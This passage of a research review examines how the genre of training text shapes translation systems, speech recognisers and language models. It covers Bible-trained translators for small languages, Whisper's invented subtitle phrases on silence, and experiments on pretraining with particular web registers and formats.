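| LeCA | 0.84 | 0.96 | 18.73 | 17.47 |
| CPT | 2.88 | 6.10 | 18.62 | 22.16 |
| Combined | 5.43 | 13.26 | 39.32 | 41.92 |

One English test sentence was an instruction to use the patient's other eye medicine last if it is an ointment. The baseline's Maltese translation replaced the medicine with *il-mara* ("the woman"). Google Translate translated the whole output back into English as "if the other woman is someone else, she should be punished in the end", though some of that wording may come from Google Translate itself. LeCA's Polish translation of a sentence about a banking union begins with *przetoż*, an archaic word for "therefore", and ends with *lichwiarze* ("usurers").

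The order of training helps explain the scores. CPT trains the network on medical or government text first, but its last stage uses only Bible verses, so the network still learns to write the new language from scripture and its outputs keep their religious tone. DALI includes text from the new domain in the last stage, and the religious phrasing is gone from the printed examples.

DALI's translations were still poor. In the example above, it turned the ointment into an infusion, which could harm a patient. A Polish speaker rated 25 translations of government sentences from 0 to 5 for meaning, and the average was 0.12 for the baseline and 0.20 for DALI. The experiment can't show how much of the baseline's failure was due to genre, because Marashian and colleagues did not train a system on the same amount of news or conversation for comparison. About 7,000 sentences of any kind may be too few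 to learn a language from.

An experiment on Kiriol, the Portuguese-based creole of Guinea-Bissau, gives a better idea of how much the type of training text matters. For *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain*, Rowe, Gow-Smith and Hepple (2025) collected 29,876 Bible verses, about 7,100 paragraphs from the Jehovah's Witnesses and 1,603 example sentences from a dictionary. They trained small systems from scratch to translate between Kiriol and English or Portuguese, and tested them on 1,000 of the dictionary sentences, which cover everyday subjects such as food, family and work.

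Systems trained on the Bible and *Watchtower* averaged 4.23 BLEU. Adding 300 to 600 of the remaining dictionary sentences raised the score by 4.0 to 6.7 points, while adding the 6,880 *Watchtower* paragraphs to the Bible had raised it only modestly. The best systems used every source, with the dictionary sentences repeated five times, and averaged 11.9.

A few hundred dictionary sentences therefore raised test scores more than thousands of religious ones. But the test came from the same dictionary, so the systems may have learned its style rather than that of everyday speakers. The dictionary's sentences are short and simple, and systems trained on the shorter half of the religious sentences also did better on the test than those trained on the longer half. Adding the dictionary sentences made almost no difference to a native speaker's ratings of sample translations, probably because all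 the translations were still too poor.

Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data*, reached a similar result for Guarani Mbya, an Indigenous language of South America. They further trained a German–English translation system on the Bible, but it still could not translate everyday sentences successfully.

### Values and consent

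Hutchinson objects to treating scripture as ordinary data. He searched the field's research papers for sentences that describe the Bible and found that most concerned its size, availability and number of languages, while few mentioned religion. In a sample of 88 papers that mention the Bible, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language.

He argues that scripture expresses values and that models tend to reproduce the values in their training text. He also argues that using these texts raises ethical questions even if a system's output shows no trace of scripture. Many of the translations were meant to convert people, sometimes as part of colonial rule, and a researcher who buys text from a missionary organisation may help fund its work. The speakers of a language, or the followers of a religion, may not have agreed to this use of their texts.

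Hutchinson asks researchers to discuss the issue in their papers and to consult the people affected. He does not call for a ban, and he acknowledges that some Indigenous communities have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. Meta's researchers, who trained speech systems on the New Testament, consulted Christian ethicists and report in *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) that most Christians would not consider the text too sacred for machine learning. That consultation addresses the concerns of Christians, but not those of a community that received the text from missionaries.

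The usual defense of training on scripture is that many languages would otherwise have no translation system. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (2024) used New Testament verses in 39 Indigenous languages for its experiments because there was little other parallel text. It accepts such use in the laboratory, but not in a public system unless the community explicitly agrees. *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (2025) describes translators for Indigenous languages built without any religious text.

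The reply is strongest for languages like the 13 in Northeast India for which a search found no other public text. The results for Kiriol and Guarani Mbya weaken it, because a system trained only on religious text can barely translate everyday sentences. Such a system may be a good starting point, but it needs new sentences from speakers to become useful. Researchers can seek the consent that Hutchinson wants when they collect those sentences.

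### Newer data and newer models

Recent projects are adding other kinds of text, but many still rely mainly on scripture. The corpus in *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026) consists mainly of Bible verses, with some stories and conversations. The paper identifies the main limitation of such data as vocabulary and register that differ from everyday language. *Context Volume Drives Performance* (2026) addresses the same problem in Dhao, a language of eastern Indonesia, using a Bible translation and a published grammar.

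*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project to translate 1,600 languages, also uses the Bible but notes that the Bible's language is often old and formal. It adds dictionaries, smaller collections for particular languages, and web pages and PDF documents in more than 2,000 languages. It is uncertain how much variety the web pages add, because many of those in the smallest languages may also contain scripture.

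It is unclear how often today's large language models drift into religious language when they write in small languages. Earlier, smaller models showed signs of it. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* reports varying degrees of religious bias in models trained on JW300, and *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) describes grammatical but religious completions as a sign that a model had learned little beyond religious text. Large models have seen many other genres in other languages, which should help. However, the Kiriol systems were too small to test this, and Marashian and colleagues left large language models to future work.

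The shortage of text also makes the problem hard to detect. For many small languages, the Bible is the main source of test sentences as well as training text. Rowe and colleagues point to earlier work that trained systems for over 1,000 languages on the Bible and tested them only on other Bible verses. A system that turned every sentence into scripture could score well on such a test.

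## Speech recognisers trained on scripture readings and on subtitles

When speech is clear, the sound determines nearly every word a speech recogniser writes, so the training text has less influence than it does in translation. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) was trained on readings of the New Testament, yet it added hardly any religious wording to its transcripts of clear speech. OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on online transcripts, often writes phrases like "Thank you for watching!" when nobody is speaking.

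### New Testament readings

For *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages*, Meta's researchers collected 44,700 hours of New Testament readings in 1,107 languages, along with the text. They cut the recordings into verses of about 12 seconds and trained recognisers on them. On test recordings in 54 languages, their multilingual recogniser had less than half of Whisper's word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words.

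They then tested whether the recognisers wrote religious language where it didn't belong. They could not find speakers of most of the languages, so they identified suspect words automatically, by comparing the training text with Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages:

frequency ratio = word's share of the New Testament text ÷ word's share of Common Crawl

A word counted as biased if the ratio was at least 2. The table applies this rule to three words, using invented numbers.

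| Word (all figures invented) | Share of New Testament text | Share of Common Crawl | Ratio | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lord | 0.30% | 0.05% | 6 | Yes |
| you | 3.00% | 1.20% | 2.5 | Yes |
| water | 0.05% | 0.04% | 1.25 | No |

The researchers had the MMS models transcribe FLEURS, a collection of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences. They did the same with models trained on other FLEURS recordings, then measured what share of each model's output was biased words. Averaged over 51 languages, this share was 0.7 percentage points higher for the MMS models, though in many languages the two shares were the same. Biased words were also much less common in the MMS models' output than in their training text.

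The religious influence was probably smaller still, since Meta's researchers say their method has "low precision", meaning that it flags many words that aren't religious. They consulted native speakers of the languages with the largest differences. In Mongolian, most of the suspect words were ordinary vocabulary. In Persian, only two were religious, the words for "Jesus" and for "spirit" or "ghost". MMS wrote them four times in the whole test set, and the comparison model never did. The English list included *you*, *that* and *they*. The two English models wrote "Jesus" equally often, neither wrote "Christ" or "Lord", and MMS wrote "men" six times to the other model's five.

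Common words also dominate the total. In the invented example, *you* makes up ten times as much of the New Testament text as *lord*. An excess of *you* could still be an effect of genre, since scripture contains a lot of direct speech. But the comparison models were trained on encyclopaedia sentences, where direct address is rare, and may have produced *you* too rarely. Comparing both outputs with the correct transcripts would show which model's rate was wrong. The checks that were run found nothing like the usurers that a Bible-trained translation system put into a sentence about a banking union.

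The readers' gender also had little effect on accuracy. Most of them seemed to be men, but average error rates for male and female speakers were very similar across 27 languages, with men having the higher rate in 14 and women in 13.

Training on a narrow source can still reduce accuracy somewhat. *Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) tested recognisers for three Ghanaian languages on Bible recordings and on recordings about adolescent health. The share of wrong characters was higher on the health recordings in Twi (20.9% versus 17.0%) and Ewe (18.9% versus 17.9%), but lower in Dagbani (19.5% versus 25.2%), perhaps because the health recordings suited that model acoustically. These error rates don't measure whether the mistakes sounded biblical.

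### Subtitle phrases without speech

Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio with transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each segment with the text that fell within it. Many online transcripts label who is talking, so an early version of Whisper guessed speakers' names, nearly always wrongly. The researchers fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without such labels.

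The released versions of Whisper also sometimes write subtitle credits and other text that nobody spoke. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects examples of what Whisper writes for silence, including *Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017*, a subtitle credit for a German public broadcaster, and a Romanian reminder to like and subscribe. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports a credit beginning *Untertitel von* ("Subtitles by") at the end of a transcribed conversation. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Subtitles created by amara.org, QTSS etc* described a transcript in which an Italian subtitle credit appeared 288 times.

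Whisper rarely adds such phrases when someone is speaking. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips from American interviews through Whisper in 2023. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. When one speaker said "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Of the transcripts with invented text, only 8% contained thanks to viewers, imitations of video presenters or web addresses, while 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, and 13% contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses.

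Rates are far higher when nobody is speaking. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested several versions of Whisper on clips whose correct transcript is empty. One was a Malay version further trained on a mixture that included non-speech audio. The last row of the table uses clips in which a synthetic voice actually says one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent.

| Test | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper turbo | Malay version of turbo |
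|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote words for room noise (42 clips) | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Wrote words for music (600 clips) | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Wrote words for other sounds (1,168 clips) | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Recovered a phrase actually spoken (6,267 clips) | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% |

Both OpenAI models produced output for every non-speech clip, even if it was only a full stop. Zolkepli ran them without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's software, and some of the music may have contained singing. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites 2025 tests in which large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of non-speech recordings, so the rate depends heavily on the clips, the settings and what counts as text.

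The same invented phrases recur, including "Thank you for watching", its Malay equivalent, "so" and the Russian for "to be continued". Zolkepli merged four public lists of such phrases into one list of 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On real recordings without speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list, compared with roughly a fifth on clips with speech. The list also includes fillers and fragments, so not all of these matches are subtitle phrases.

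### Evidence for the subtitle origin

Radford and colleagues did not name the websites that supplied Whisper's training data. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) describes the data as mainly YouTube videos, but OpenAI's Whisper paper doesn't support that. Koenecke and colleagues cite news reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. The transcripts were for training GPT-4, so the reports don't show what Whisper itself was trained on.

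The phrases themselves are better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to produce a credit with a date and the name of a particular German broadcaster unless it was trained on one. Whisper's training data therefore almost certainly included subtitles.

How the credits became attached to silence is less certain. Healy suggests that subtitlers often add them at the end of a file, when the talking has stopped. Cutting the recordings into segments would then pair silence or closing music with a credit. This is plausible because Radford and colleagues found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, although they tried to remove the worst sources. Researchers could test this directly by retraining Whisper without the credits and seeing whether the phrases disappear, as the speaker names did.

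### Whether silence leaves the prior in charge

Zolkepli argues that the prior takes over when the audio provides little evidence, as the mixture formula in the first section would predict. The rates for different recordings support this. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on several collections and kept the clips in which it wrote words when there was no detectable speech or got stuck repeating itself. These made up 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which contains noisy YouTube audio, but 0.05% of clips from parliamentary speeches. The figure was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but contains only segments trimmed to speech.

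Pauses within speech seem to matter less. In Koenecke and colleagues' study, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Among the speakers with aphasia, non-vocal sound took up 42.4% of the running time in clips with invented text and 40.6% in the rest.

However, Whisper seems to treat silence as evidence that a video is ending, rather than as a lack of evidence. If it fell back on its overall prior, it should write whatever is most common in 680,000 hours of transcripts, which is presumably ordinary talk. "So" fits that prediction, but "Thank you for watching" is probably rare in the transcripts as a whole and common only at the end of videos. The text that accompanied silence in training therefore matters more than the prior for the whole corpus.

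Whisper also had some opportunity to learn the right response, because Radford and colleagues included segments without speech in its training, with a special marker as the correct output. However, they found the marker's probability too unreliable to use alone. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) detected these hallucinations from the internal activity of Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound. By altering that activity, they cut the share of non-speech clips with hallucinations from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The encoder's activity therefore contains relevant information that the part of Whisper that writes the text uses poorly.

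### Differences in design

The contrast between MMS and Whisper may have little to do with scripture and subtitles. MMS uses a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of audio, the network predicts a letter or a blank, and the program then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. In simplified form:

p(symbols | audio) = p(symbol 1 | audio) × p(symbol 2 | audio) × …

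Like a neural translation system, Whisper predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, so "Thank you for" makes "watching" likely even if nobody says it in the audio. A CTC model doesn't use the letters it has already written, and it can easily represent silence with blanks. It can still learn some common word patterns, because the network processes each slice of audio together with the audio around it. Radford and colleagues suggested training a CTC version of Whisper to find out how much the text-generating part contributes, but did not do so.

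The training data also differed in how well the text matched the sound. The New Testament readers read from the text, and Meta's researchers discarded verses where a trial recogniser's output differed too much from it. MMS was therefore trained on little text that nobody had spoken.

Finally, the bias test used clear readings, whereas Whisper's subtitle phrases appear mostly on silence and noise. Meta's researchers did not report what MMS outputs when nobody is speaking. A recogniser with Whisper's design, trained on loosely matched scripture recordings, might well produce verses. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train both designs on both kinds of text and test each resulting model on speech and silence.

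### Remedies and newer recognisers

A simple remedy is to delete phrases the model is known to invent from the transcript, but that also deletes them when someone says them. Training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can have the same effect. In the table above, the Malay version of Whisper invented far less text than the original but missed more of the phrases that were spoken.

Zolkepli therefore trained large-v3 on both silence and synthetic speech containing the phrases. Adding the speech reduced invented words in 31 of 33 pairs of training runs, and in 32 it improved transcription of the phrases when they were spoken. Every run used the same number of clips, so the models trained with speech had fewer silent clips to learn from, yet they usually invented fewer words. They apparently learned to use the audio to decide whether to write a phrase.

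The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-noise clips, down from 26, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. But it still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without speech, and its average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398. The recovery score may also overstate its performance, because the training and test phrases came from the same synthetic voices. *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which adjusts selected attention heads, reports a reduction of over 80% in non-speech hallucinations with no loss of accuracy on speech.

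In 2023, other companies' recognisers did not seem to invent text as Whisper did. Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable inventions from five rival services, but tested them only on the 187 clips where Whisper had failed, so they would have missed failures on other clips. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, ran all six services on 6,185 clips. They confirmed 56 cases of invented text from Whisper, 16 of which contained YouTube captions or website text, and again found none from the others. However, they checked the rivals less systematically, and the transcripts date from October 2023.

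Newer recognisers still produce text when nobody speaks. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on whispered speech, tested several on noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR produced text for 25.2% of the recordings and FunASR for 29.3%, while the paper's own system, which is trained to recognise unclear signals, did so for 4.5%. These figures aren't comparable with Zolkepli's, which come from different clips, and they don't show whether the text resembled subtitles.

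Some newer models are also trained partly on Whisper's transcripts, including Nvidia's Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, both from 2025. A filter first removed known hallucinations from the transcripts. Zolkepli argues that filtering removes examples of the failure without training the new model to output nothing when there is no speech, but did not test either model. Canary's developers added non-speech audio to its training for this reason. There is some evidence against Zolkepli's argument. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, hallucinates less than the original on long recordings.

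## Language models pretrained on one register at a time

In an ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models with one thing changed or removed. This can isolate the effect of training text, which comparing MMS with Whisper can't do. Myntti and colleagues ran an ablation on the registers of the English web, training 19 language models of the same design and size, each on a different selection of pages.

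### Sorting web pages by register

*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues, 2024) describes the classifier that labelled the pages. Its scheme has nine main registers, such as Narrative, Opinion and How-to, and 16 narrower ones, such as News within Narrative and Recipe within How-to. The researchers trained a multilingual network on hand-labelled web pages, about two thirds of them in English.

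The classifier assigns each page a probability for every register. Myntti and colleagues applied every label with a probability of at least 0.4, so a page could have no label, one or several. A page with more than one main label is a hybrid. In one Swedish hybrid, a blogger describes the breakfast she ate before going out to pick berries, then gives the recipe.

The labels are only moderately reliable. On English pages, the classifier scored 72 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, and 75 when it used only the nine main registers. Larger networks did no better, apparently because the pages themselves are hard to label. When Henriksson and colleagues removed the 24% of pages with the most doubtful labels, the English score rose to 84. People disagree about such pages too; in the English collection, at least three of four annotators chose the same register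 for only 69% of pages.

Machine Translation is the least certain class in English. The English annotators never used that label, so the classifier had only translated pages in other languages to learn it from.

### Average scores

Myntti and colleagues trained each model, which had 1.71 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens. They took the pages from a version of the HPLT web corpus without its final cleaning step, since cleaning might remove more of some registers than of others. For comparison, they trained one model on a random sample of all the pages and another on FineWeb, a widely used web corpus with stricter filtering.

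They tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the best ending to a passage, and in WinoGrande it picks what a pronoun refers to. PIQA covers physical tasks, SIQA covers social situations, and CommonsenseQA covers everyday knowledge. OpenBookQA and the two parts of ARC cover science, and MMLU covers 57 subjects, from anatomy to US politics.

The table gives two averages from the paper's appendix. The first weights the nine benchmarks equally. The second is the test software's average, which counts each MMLU subject as a separate benchmark. Guessing would score about 31% on the first and 26% on the second.

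| Training text | Nine benchmarks counted equally | Each MMLU subject counted separately |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination of registers | 47.5% | 33.2% |
| FineWeb | 46.6% | 33.1% |
| Hybrid of How-to and Informational Description | 46.5% | 31.5% |
| All pages, unsorted | 45.7% | 32.8% |
| Description of a thing or person (narrower class) | 45.2% | 33.0% |
| Opinion | 44.7% | 31.8% |
| How-to | 44.7% | 29.4% |
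| Narrative | 44.1% | 29.7% |
| Informational Description | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Interactive Discussion | 43.1% | 29.8% |
| Spoken | 42.2% | 30.4% |
| News (narrower class) | 41.8% | 30.5% |
| Informational Persuasion, such as advertising | 39.3% | 27.7% |
| Machine Translation | 37.4% | 28.1% |
| Lyrical | 35.8% | 27.1% |

On the equally weighted average, no main register did as well as the unsorted pages, though the hybrid class did slightly better. Opinion, which includes reviews, opinion blogs and sermons, did surprisingly well. News did badly, and Myntti and colleagues note that this conflicts with Norwegian research on copyrighted text.

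The second average changes the order, putting Informational Description first, ahead of the unsorted pages and the best combination, and News above both Narrative and How-to. Myntti and colleagues chose the equal average so that MMLU would not dominate, which is reasonable, but their claim that no single register beats a mixture depends on that choice. They also trained only one model on each selection, so nobody knows how much a score would vary if they repeated the training. The gap between Lyrical and Opinion is too large to be due to chance variation in training, but differences of a few tenths may be.

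Some registers had too little text for a full run, so training went through the Spoken pages 3.1 times and the Lyrical pages about five times. Repetition probably doesn't explain the Lyrical model's low score, since it already scored poorly during the first pass. A model trained on songs and poems might have abilities that none of the nine benchmarks test.

### Strengths of each register

The How-to model beat almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag but was among the worst on MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The two averages in the table imply MMLU scores of about 27% for How-to, 31% for the unsorted pages and 32% for Informational Description, compared with 25% for guessing. Informational Description also led on both parts of ARC. Opinion was strong on CommonsenseQA, SIQA and WinoGrande.

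The model pretrained on narrative did well on SIQA and WinoGrande but scored barely above chance on the harder part of ARC. The evidence that stories help with social reasoning is weak, because no model's SIQA score rose by more than about three points during training.

Models trained on How-to text may do well on HellaSwag and PIQA because these benchmarks resemble their training data. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and PIQA's questions are about the household objects and materials that instructions describe. Myntti and colleagues add that some benchmark questions may have leaked onto the web, and that the classifier could have put most of them in one register.

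They then combined the more successful classes, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. A model trained on equal parts of the hybrid class, How-to, and Description scored 46.6%, the same as one trained on FineWeb. Adding Opinion raised the score to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding Narrative to those four lowered it to 47.2%, and adding Interactive Discussion as well lowered it to 46.4%. A final version with Spoken text scored 46.5%.

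Myntti and colleagues credit Opinion with the improvement, especially on CommonsenseQA, but each addition also reduced the share of everything else. Adding Opinion cut the How-to and hybrid pages from two thirds of the training text to half. Because How-to text was weak on CommonsenseQA, some of the improvement may have come from having less of it. Similarly, Interactive Discussion may have done harm only by displacing more useful text.

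The best combination has a very different mix of registers from the web. How-to makes up only 1.8% of the English data in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*.

### Separating topic from format

Registers also differ in topic. How-to pages are often about cooking or repairs, and news is often about politics or sport, so Myntti and colleagues' results reflect both register and topic. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labeled each page separately by topic and format, with 24 categories of each. Format means a page's style, purpose and origin, which is close to genre as used here. For example, a research paper about the law has the topic Crime & Law and the format Academic Writing.

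In a labelled web corpus of 200 billion tokens, topic and format were nearly independent, with an overlap of about 0.10 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When a program sorted the pages into 24 groups by similarity, without using the labels, the groups overlapped with topic at 0.46 but with format at only 0.13. A developer who relies on automatic grouping will therefore mostly see topics and miss genres.

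To find out which formats help, Wettig and colleagues worked in four steps:

1. They trained 512 tiny models, each on a different random mixture of formats.
2. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to questions from MMLU and HellaSwag.
3. They fitted a formula that predicts this result from the mixture, and searched it for the best mixture. No format could exceed 6.5 times its natural share.
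4. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of the chosen mixture.

They repeated the procedure for topics. The table shows some of the format mixtures. Its last column shows the formats that remain after filtering with FineWeb-Edu, which scores pages for educational value.

| Format | Share of corpus | Chosen for MMLU | Chosen for HellaSwag | Chosen for both | After FineWeb-Edu |
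|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blog | 22.9% | 26.4% | 31.5% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| News article | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 8.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 4.4% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.3% | 20.2% | 20.3% | 6.7% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 6.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
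| User review | 1.9% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

These mixtures are consistent with several of Myntti and colleagues' findings, although the two groups used different labels and methods. Both found instructions useful for HellaSwag and little value in news or transcribed speech. The search removed user reviews almost entirely, but this does not necessarily contradict Myntti and colleagues' favourable results for Opinion, because reviews are only part of that register and Wettig and colleagues did not optimise for the three benchmarks on which it did best.

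Changing the formats raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 53.4%, and changing the topics raised it to 53.7%. The effects differed by benchmark. On HellaSwag, the new formats raised the score from 57.5% to 60.9%, while the new topics lowered it to 56.2%. On the easier part of ARC, the new formats raised the score from 62.2% to 65.8%, and the new topics raised it to 70.3%. This fits the idea that answering science questions depends mainly on what a model has read about, while choosing the ending of a how-to passage depends more on what kind of text it has read.

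To use both mixtures at once, Wettig and colleagues multiplied them:

share(topic, format) = share(topic) × share(format)

In the mixture for both benchmarks, science and technology makes up 25.5% and tutorials 20.3%, so science tutorials should make up the product of the two, about 5.2%. Where the corpus held too little text of some kind, the mixture included all of it and more of the other kinds. The combined mixture scored 54.6%, so format still added something once the topics had changed. This is better evidence for an effect of genre than the ablation by register is, though format and topic are not fully separated, because some formats go with some topics, as documentation does with software. A stricter test would compare models trained on text about the same topic in different formats, such as health news and health forums.

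Developers can also change the balance of genres unintentionally when they filter for quality. The FineWeb-Edu filter more than quadrupled the share of knowledge articles and roughly halved that of comment sections. When Wettig and colleagues copied only the filter's balance of topics and formats, and picked pages at random within each, they kept 84% of its average benefit. They kept 35% when they did the same for DCLM-fasttext, a filter that favours text resembling conversations with GPT-4. Part of what developers call quality is therefore a preference for certain topics and genres. Filtering also works well with deliberate mixing, since adding the researchers' own mixture to FineWeb-Edu raised its score from 54.2% to 56.2%.

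Later work has mostly adopted the topic labels. *Olmix* (2026) uses billion-parameter models to test ways of choosing a mixture, and its main experiments divide web text by topic alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a large open model, reports dividing web pages by topic and then favouring pages with higher quality scores within each topic. The balance of genres in such a model's training data probably depends in part on which genres its quality filter scores highly. *LinMix* (2026) is an exception, with experiments on 288 pairs of topic and format that cover 94% of the corpus. Formats are still broad categories, and *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) points out that work on mixing has ignored whether a text tells a story.

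### Formal and informal Québec French

Further training on one register can also change a model already trained on many. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) continued training nine general models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 30 million tokens of Québec French. They trained one version of each model on formal text from public-domain literature, Wikipedia and a newspaper, and the other on informal text, mainly from web forums and social media, with a little transcribed speech.

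In the main test, models chose the meaning of each of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten definitions. Models trained on formal text scored 5.3 points higher on average than those trained on informal text. Most of that gap came from the informal text, which made eight of the nine models worse and lowered the average by 4.0 points from the original models. Formal text raised it by only 1.2 points. But informal text improved all nine models' understanding of standard French expressions, by 5.0 points on average, so a developer who tested only standard French would have thought that training on informal Québec text was working well.

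Grammar scores barely changed, with no model gaining or losing more than 2.0 points on sentence pairs that contrast correct Québec French with a common error.

CroissantLLM, a small French–English model, started with the lowest score on Québec expressions and gained the most. Training on formal text raised its score from 27.5 to 35.7, while informal text raised it only to 28.2. To find out which source mattered, Khan and colleagues trained this model on the full collection with one source removed at a time, keeping the total at 30 million tokens.

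| Text removed | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.7 |
| Literature | 28.3 |
| Wikipedia | 33.8 |
| News | 34.8 |
| Forums and social media | 34.9 |
| Speech and video comments | 33.7 |

Removing literature from the training text eliminated nearly all the benefit, but removing Wikipedia, a formal source twice the size of the literature, left the score unchanged, so formality was not the cause. Khan and colleagues suggest that older literary works contain the traditional expressions in the test. If so, the benefit came from vocabulary that happens to be concentrated in one genre. Doubling the mixed text to 60 million tokens added only 0.1 points.

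CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no reading questions in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text and to 38.9 after training on informal text. The test has only 178 questions, so these figures are rough, but both losses are large. When general French text replaced half the Québec text in a mixed collection, the reading score recovered to 50.1, with no loss on Québec expressions.

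Khan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in each model, which may have limited the larger models' gains. They also tested only comprehension, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained on forum posts starts to write in that style.

### *May* and *must*

A model can also learn too little from a register to pick up its habits. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences like "Alex must be at school", which can express an obligation or a conclusion. Earlier counts suggest that the usual meaning depends on register. *Must* expresses obligation 84% of the time in mostly written American English, but a conclusion 65% of the time in a collection of British conversations between mothers and young children.

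Başar and colleagues compared small models trained on about five million words of child-directed speech with similar models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. They also tested three larger models trained on general text. For each meaning of a verb, they averaged a model's internal representations of the verb across example sentences that used that meaning. They then checked whether the verb in a new sentence was closer to the average for the correct meaning, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

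| Model | *May* / *must*, with a helpful context | *May* / *must*, mother–child talk without context |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, speech to children | 69% / 64% | 70% / 74% |
| Small GPT-2, Wikipedia | 74% / 66% | 67% / 74% |
| Small RoBERTa, speech to children | 49% / 55% | 82% / 83% |
| Small RoBERTa, Wikipedia | 44% / 38% | 76% / 89% |
| GPT-2 | 96% / 97% | 42% / 42% |
| RoBERTa | 100% / 94% | 85% / 86% |
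| Pythia | 95% / 93% | 64% / 60% |

The small models resembled each other regardless of their training text, and those trained on speech to children had no consistent advantage on mother–child talk. Model size mattered more than domain in this comparison, but the larger models were also trained on far more text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and amount of training.

The larger models did show a default. On isolated sentences from Europarl and film subtitles, GPT-2 recognised 99% of the uses of *must* that meant obligation but only 8% of those that meant a conclusion. With a helpful context, it recognised 97% of both. The mixture formula predicts this pattern, but its prediction did not hold for GPT-2 on *may* in mother–child talk, where the test had only 32 examples. Başar and colleagues took the frequencies of each meaning from published counts rather than from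 the models' own training text.

### A travel article in reply to a greeting

All of these studies measured what models know or understand, not how they write. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) gives an example of what such tests can miss. It describes a Spanish-language cybersecurity assistant with only 42 million parameters, which its developers trained first on film subtitles and then on other material. They also built a version that started with web prose instead. That version wrote sound Spanish, but it answered a greeting with something like a paragraph from a travel article.

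The developers conclude that the first training text set the model's default style and that later training could not fully replace it. They consider this problem especially severe in very small chat models and recommend that training for such models begin with text in the register of the answers they should give. The models in Myntti and colleagues' study were about 40 times larger, and a multiple-choice test would not have shown whether they had the same tendency.

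## Language models trained only on old or openly licensed text

Copyright limits which genres are available to developers who use only text they clearly have the right to copy, whereas Myntti and colleagues could choose which registers of the web to train on. In the United States, documents written by federal employees and books published before 1931 are in the public domain. Many programmers license their code for reuse, and many scientists do the same with their papers because of open-access rules. Recent novels, newspaper articles, emails and product reviews are mostly still under copyright.

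### A corpus of science, code and law

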